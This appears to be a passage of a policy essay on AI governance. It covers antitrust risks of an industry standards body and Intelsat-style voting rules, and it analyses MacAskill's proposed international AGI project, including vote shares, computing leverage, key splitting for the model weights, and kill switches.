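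Public-interest critics complain instead that the companies will measure the wrong things. Nguyen and colleagues expect the public to distrust a body that tests for the dangers companies and security agencies fear but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They would reserve seats for public-interest groups and allied governments, and protect funding for assessing effects on people's rights. Other critics doubt that the industry should police itself at all. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry body, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organizations to answer public concern.

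The developers can fairly reply that they asked for a supervisor. The Standards Authority's founders first wanted federal oversight, and settled for a private body after the executive order stalled. Amodei's description of the White House accord as a start suggests he still wants more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has welcomed federal safety requirements but doesn't think companies have to wait for them. Starting without the government is reasonable if the alternative is nothing. But founders who expect a supervisor later could show it by writing a charter that gives the supervisor control of the membership threshold and appeals as soon as it exists.

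### The lawsuit over a shared slowdown

An agreement among competitors can also break antitrust law, even when its purpose is safety. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs want to represent all paid subscribers in the country, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

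The complaint is about the pace of AI development, not the Standards Authority itself. Amodei's essay of September 12 urged the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis said publicly the same day that they agreed. The plaintiffs say this amounted to an illegal agreement that made their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described intense pressure not to slow down alone. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

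The plaintiffs will have to show that four executives made a commitment to one another, rather than just voicing the same opinion in public, and that the commitment changed what subscribers received. The companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment when the suit became public.

A standards body could make such a case easier to bring, because the companies would be meeting, voting and writing rules together instead of only making public statements. The Supreme Court's decisions on boiler controls and plastic conduit show that a safety purpose doesn't protect a standards body from antitrust law if companies use it against a competitor. The founders could reduce the risk by agreeing only on how to test models and what counts as passing, and letting each company choose its own release dates. Publishing drafts and giving smaller developers votes would also make it harder to use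 a standard to shut out rivals.

Amodei asked the government for more certainty than that. He wanted a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," and said that the government would not need to take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need an exemption to begin. The idea has met resistance from several directions:

- Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law.
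- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.
- The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging," meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption that companies sought from Congress and regulators as broad, which is hard to square with Amodei's narrow one.
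- Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse" and propose their own way to structure safety talks until Washington takes the lead.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) discusses whether existing law is enough for competitors that cooperate on safety, or whether regulators should give clearer guidance. Regulators could, for example, tell companies in advance that they may share test methods and incident reports, without allowing them to agree on prices or release dates.

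Thomas also wants an antitrust exemption for safety coordination, but as part of a law that creates a supervisor. The exemption and the supervisor belong together because, without an agency that could overrule the Standards Authority, the possibility of an antitrust suit would be one of the few outside limits on what its members could agree to do. If Congress granted the exemption first, the companies would have less reason to accept a supervisor later.

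## Jointly built AI: votes by investment, computing power and model weights

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would judge models that its members had built separately. Members that build a model together also have to decide who owns it, who may run it and who keeps it if they fall out. The closest precedent for a model built jointly by governments is Intelsat, which ran a global satellite network and gave its members votes according to how much they invested.

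### Intelsat under American control

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of mostly West European countries founded Intelsat under a temporary treaty in August 1964. Each country either invested in its own name or chose a telecommunications operator to invest for it. The American investor was Comsat, a private company that Congress had set up two years earlier.

Members divided the costs, which they estimated at $200 million, according to how much they were likely to use the satellites. Each then had votes equal to its percentage of the costs. Comsat's share was 61%, according to the treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). (Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives 60.1%, but the shares in the treaty add up to 100% only if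 Comsat has 61%.)

Comsat could therefore win any decision that needed an ordinary majority. For 14 kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, a proposal's supporters needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held. Comsat needed at least 12.5 votes from other members to pass these proposals, and the other members could not pass them without Comsat.

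| Members | Votes in 1964 | Votes if newcomers took their maximum |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European members | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

At first, the United States needed some European votes to reach the required margin of 12.5. But if members had not agreed on a budget, contract, launch or type of satellite for the initial network within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes. The United States had insisted on including all three in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. A united Europe could therefore delay the first satellites by two months but couldn't stop them.

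Europe's position would have weakened as Intelsat grew. Newcomers could take up to 17% of the votes, which reduced everyone else's share in proportion. The United States would still have had a narrow majority, and could have found the other 12.5 votes it needed among the newcomers, without Europe. Adding members therefore mostly diluted the only bloc that could hold back the largest member, although it usually looks like a way to dilute the largest member itself.

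Forethought notes that members made most decisions unanimously, so it is hard to know how often these margins mattered. Comsat also had influence beyond its votes because it managed the network. It recommended the type of satellite, drafted the budgets and chose the contractors, although contracts above $500,000 needed the other members' approval. Other members could nominate technicians to help assess designs, but only those Comsat accepted could take part.

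### What the 40% cap changed

The other countries accepted these terms partly because the treaty was temporary. It called for a permanent replacement by January 1970 but stayed in force until one took effect in February 1973. The delay gave the United States three more years under rules that favored it.

Under the permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), Intelsat recalculated each member's investment share every year from its recent use of the satellites. A member that accounted for 5% of the use supplied 5% of the capital, which is close to Olson and Zeckhauser's advice to divide costs in proportion to benefits. Each member's vote on the board of governors followed its share, counting mainly the part that came from international traffic.

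No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and any excess went to the other governors in equal parts. A proposal on a matter of substance could pass in two ways:

- Governors with at least two-thirds of the votes supported it, and there were at least four of them.
- All but three of the governors supported it, however few votes they had.

A governor with 40% of the votes could block the first route alone, since the others had only 60%. It needed three allies to block the second. On a board of 25, for example, 22 governors could outvote the largest member and two allies. The cap therefore left the largest member with strong blocking power, but not a complete veto.

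The two-thirds rule also did more than the cap to stop the United States from passing proposals alone. Without the cap, a member with 50% of the votes would still have needed another 17% to reach two-thirds, and the cap raised that to 27%.

The yearly recalculation reduced American power much further. Comsat's share was 23% in 1985, according to the Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout*, and 19% in 1996, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Comsat was still the largest investor, but the 40% cap no longer affected it. Its share had also fallen below the one-third needed to block a two-thirds vote alone.

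Comsat gave up the management more slowly. It kept managing the network under a contract that ended in 1979, six years after the new treaty took effect and 15 years after Comsat began. At first, Intelsat's new secretary general had no authority to supervise Comsat, and could watch its major contract negotiations but not take part. The treaty required a director general with authority over Comsat to take office by the end of 1976.

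The United States kept some power that no voting rule could remove. *Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin, 2005) describes how Congress passed a law in 2000 requiring Intelsat to privatize. Comsat had held only about a fifth of the investment a few years earlier, but Congress controlled access to the American market. Competition from private satellites and undersea cables had also weakened other rich countries' support for Intelsat, so Congress may have met little resistance.

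### CERN, the Global Environment Facility and the IMF

Intelsat gave more votes to members that used and paid for more of its system. The founding documents of three other international bodies set different rules for how money affects votes.

| Body | How members pay | How they vote | Can one large payer block a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Mostly in proportion to national income | One vote per country | Only where the convention requires unanimity, such as admitting a new member |
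| Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in poorer countries | Voluntary contributions, mostly from richer countries | If they can't reach consensus, 60% of participating countries and 60% of contributions must both be in favor | Only if it has made more than 40% of contributions |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Financial commitments based largely on the size of each economy | A small equal allotment of votes, with the rest in proportion to commitments; some major decisions need 85% | Yes, the United States can, with about 16.5% of the votes |

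Germany pays about a fifth of CERN's budget but has the same vote as Estonia, which is good evidence that a large contributor will sometimes accept an equal vote. However, CERN's members risk unusually little. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public, so a country that is outvoted still gets the research results. A country outvoted on an advanced AI model might lose much more.

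A large contributor can keep its veto even after its share of the votes falls below the level originally needed for one. The IMF's original articles required 80% of the votes to change members' financial commitments. Amendments later raised this to 85%, so the United States could still block these changes after its share fell below 20%.

The Global Environment Facility's double majority is probably the most useful of the three for an AI project in which one country pays most of the costs. Under it, the main funder could block a decision but could not pass one unless most of the other countries agreed.

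### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a detailed plan for a joint AI project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). His definition of AGI is stricter than some because it also requires the AI to cost less than the people whose work it can do. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the AGI.

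The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to producing advanced chips. Other countries, including China, and companies worth more than $1 trillion could join later.

Members would receive equity, meaning a share of ownership and profits, in proportion to what they invest. The United States would have 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Later members could buy 23%, and the last 10% would go to countries in good standing. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies couldn't vote.

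Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, and major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. Under the draft treaty, major decisions include choosing the developer, limiting what values the AI may have, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision, but his draft treaty does not.

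Countries that don't join could be in good standing if they didn't attack members and got permission before training models with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. They would get cheap access to some of the project's models, a share of the profits and the right to trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

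These benefits give outsiders a reason to cooperate, but no way to enforce the bargain. Half of the 10% would be divided equally and half by population, so if 190 countries qualified, each would get about 0.03% from the equal half. Only the members would vote on which outsiders were in good standing and whether to enforce the promise about sovereignty. The plan therefore leaves considerable room for collective capture by the members.

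### Could the other members stop the United States?

They could not on ordinary decisions, because the United States would have a majority by itself. On major decisions, the answer depends on how much of the equity carries votes, which the draft treaty does not make clear. Companies might buy some of the 23%, and the 10% for countries in good standing might not come with votes.

| Equity that carries votes | Total | US share of the votes | Extra equity the US needs for two-thirds |
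|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67% | 78% | None |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77% | 68% | None |
| Founders and later members, if all of them are countries | 90% | 58% | 8% |
| All of it | 100% | 52% | 15% |

In the first two cases, the United States could pass every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty. It would have this power at the start, before any other country had bought equity, and could keep it permanently if companies bought most of the 23%. The treaty could prevent this by requiring two-thirds of all equity, whether or not it carries votes.

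The rule about founders would protect the allies much better. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so the United States would need five of the other eight, and any four of those could block it. If a final treaty left out this rule, the allies would lose most of their influence.

The rule's list of major decisions leaves out some very important ones. The list includes deploying a model but not training one, so the United States could use its majority to fund a larger training run that every other founder opposed. It might also be able to use the resulting model inside the project, unless "deploy" covers internal use.

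Members would also need the project's permission to train their own models with more than 10²⁷ operations, and granting it isn't on the list either. The United States could therefore approve an American company's model and turn down a British one, as long as the American company accepted checks that its model couldn't automate AI research.

Someone must also decide which list a disputed decision belongs on. In Intelsat, the chairman of the board decided whether a question was procedural or substantive, and two-thirds of the governors, with one vote each, could overrule him. The AGI treaty has no such rule. If an ordinary vote settled these disputes, the United States could decide for itself when it needed its allies' consent.

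### Why MacAskill accepts a US majority

MacAskill doesn't think a 52% share for the United States is fair, and he calls the choice of founders unjust to most of the world's population. But he assumes that an international project needs the United States, and that the United States would refuse to join with less control. He thinks the most likely alternative is that America dominates AGI anyway, through its government or its companies, and other countries have no formal say. An American majority would also allow faster decisions.

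This is a reasonable argument for accepting an American majority if the only alternative is an American monopoly, but a weaker one for this particular bargain. In the 1960s, European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, but realized they didn't have the technology. Today the United States depends on the Dutch company ASML for chipmaking machines and on Taiwan's TSMC for the chips themselves, so its partners could probably ask for more than they got in 1964. MacAskill would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, which would give up some of that leverage.

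The American share would also be harder to reduce than it was in Intelsat. A companion note, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, recommends giving each country fixed voting power. That would stop a country from gaining votes as its economy or population grew, but it would also remove the yearly recalculation that was a major reason Comsat's share fell.

MacAskill relies instead on a later renegotiation, as in Intelsat. A permanent treaty would replace his within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. In 1964, everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could count on a better deal if they waited. A country that controlled AGI might see its lead grow, and would then have little reason to give up votes. The allies would be safer if the American share fell automatically on a fixed date unless six founders agreed to extend it.

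He has also become less sure that the world needs such a project. In a footnote, he says he now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI safe.

### Who could continue alone

A vote matters only if the losers can't carry on without the winners. In Intelsat's early years, Western countries needed an American rocket to launch a communications satellite, and from 1965 American policy was not to launch satellites that competed with Intelsat. Europe had no suitable rocket until 1979. The American monopoly on launches therefore discouraged members from leaving, even if they disliked the voting rules.

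In a joint AI project, computing power would have a similar effect. Half of the project's data centers would be in the United States. Suppose the other eight founders each hosted an equal part of the rest, and all the machines together could train a model in 100 days. If the project broke up, the United States could train the same model in 200 days with the machines on its territory. Each other founder would need 1,600 days, or more than four years, to do so alone. The United States could probably also take over computing power from American companies.

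Weights are easier to take than satellites or data centers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry in about 27 minutes. A member that copied the weights could run the model with relatively few chips, or retrain it to remove its safeguards. If the member published them, nobody could take them back. But to build a stronger successor, the member would need far more computing power, as well as the training code, data and experienced engineers.

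Those engineers would work for the contractor. The three companies that MacAskill suggests are all American or American-owned, so the US government would have legal power over the contractor whatever the project's members decided. The government used such power when it forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5. The project would formally own the models, but replacing the contractor could be as slow as replacing Comsat.

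Intelsat's treaties contain a partial remedy. They required contractors to disclose inventions they made while working for Intelsat, and let members use those inventions in the satellite system without paying royalties. An AI project could similarly require the contractor to share its training code with the founders and let their engineers work on every important part of the system. This would make the contractor easier to replace, but it would also give more people the chance to steal the code.

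### Joint models with published weights

Smaller joint efforts have mostly avoided fights over who holds the model weights by planning to publish them. In BigScience, a research collaboration that the AI company Hugging Face helped start in 2021, more than 1,000 volunteers trained the language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. The collaboration had working groups and an ethical charter, but it was not a legal entity, and it didn't give participants votes in proportion to their contributions.

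Until training finished, BigScience depended on the French public bodies that provided the computer. In July 2022, it released BLOOM's weights under a license that banned certain harmful uses. From then on, anyone could continue the work on their own machines, and no contributor could withhold the model from the others.

Publishing the weights worked well for BLOOM because the model was not especially dangerous. Training it took roughly 4 × 10²³ operations, about 1/2,500 of the threshold in MacAskill's treaty. A project that built a model capable of serious harm could not publish its weights just to keep its members equal.

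OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded project to build open models for European languages, began in 2025 with 20 universities, companies and computing centers. It has announced its members and its budget of €37.4 million, but the agreement between its members is not public, so outsiders can't tell how votes are divided or what happens if a member wants to leave with unpublished work. Publishing the finished models would prevent a member from keeping them for itself, but a member could still steer decisions during development.

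### Splitting the weights and the off switch

If a model is too dangerous to publish, MacAskill wants the weights encrypted so that unlocking them requires two-thirds of the founders to act together. He suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, which divides a secret into pieces.

A small example shows how it works. To share the number 7 among three countries so that any two can recover it, draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 4*x*. Then give each country one point on the line: (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Any two countries can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. A country with only one point could draw a line from it to any number on the axis, so it can't tell which is right. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic with very large numbers, so that a single point reveals nothing at all.)

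To require six of nine founders, the project would replace the line with a curve of the form

*y* = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

where *s* is the secret. Six points determine the curve and therefore *s*, but five do not. It would be simplest to encrypt the weights with a single long key and divide only the key. The founders would have to generate it jointly, because anyone who created it alone could keep a copy.

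This would give the United States one piece out of nine, even though it has 52% of the votes. It would also enforce the rule that the draft treaty omits, since four founders could keep the weights locked by refusing to use their pieces.

The main weakness of splitting the key is that it protects stored weights much better than weights in use, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to run or train the model. Once the founders had unlocked them for a data center in Texas, whoever controlled that building might be able to copy them. Some AI chips can keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, which would make copying harder, but a government that had the chips could spend months looking for a way around this.

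MacAskill's second safeguard is kill switches that would let the leaders of every founding country shut down the data centers. They are meant to deter the United States from seizing the machines once it had AGI. They would also let the allies stop a training run that they didn't have the votes to block. But if each founder could act alone, a single government, or a hacker who had broken into its systems, could halt the project. Requiring three founders to act together would reduce that risk. The switches would have to work even if the host country tried to disconnect them, and they couldn't stop anyone from using weights that had already been copied to a data center outside the project.

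MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the kill switches. In a milder version, which Forethought credits to Lukas Finnveden, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. If ownership matched investment, the eight allies would together own 22% of the chips, and destroying their share would leave the United States with the other 78%. If the allies owned half, they could at least double the time needed to train the next model. Their share of the chips should therefore be larger than their share of the votes.

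The treaty also needs rules for members that leave. Intelsat members could withdraw on three months' notice, but the satellites stayed with the organization. The draft AGI treaty has no withdrawal clause. The founders could agree to replace the key whenever a member left, which would make that member's old piece useless. But they would have no reliable way to check whether the member had kept a copy of the weights.
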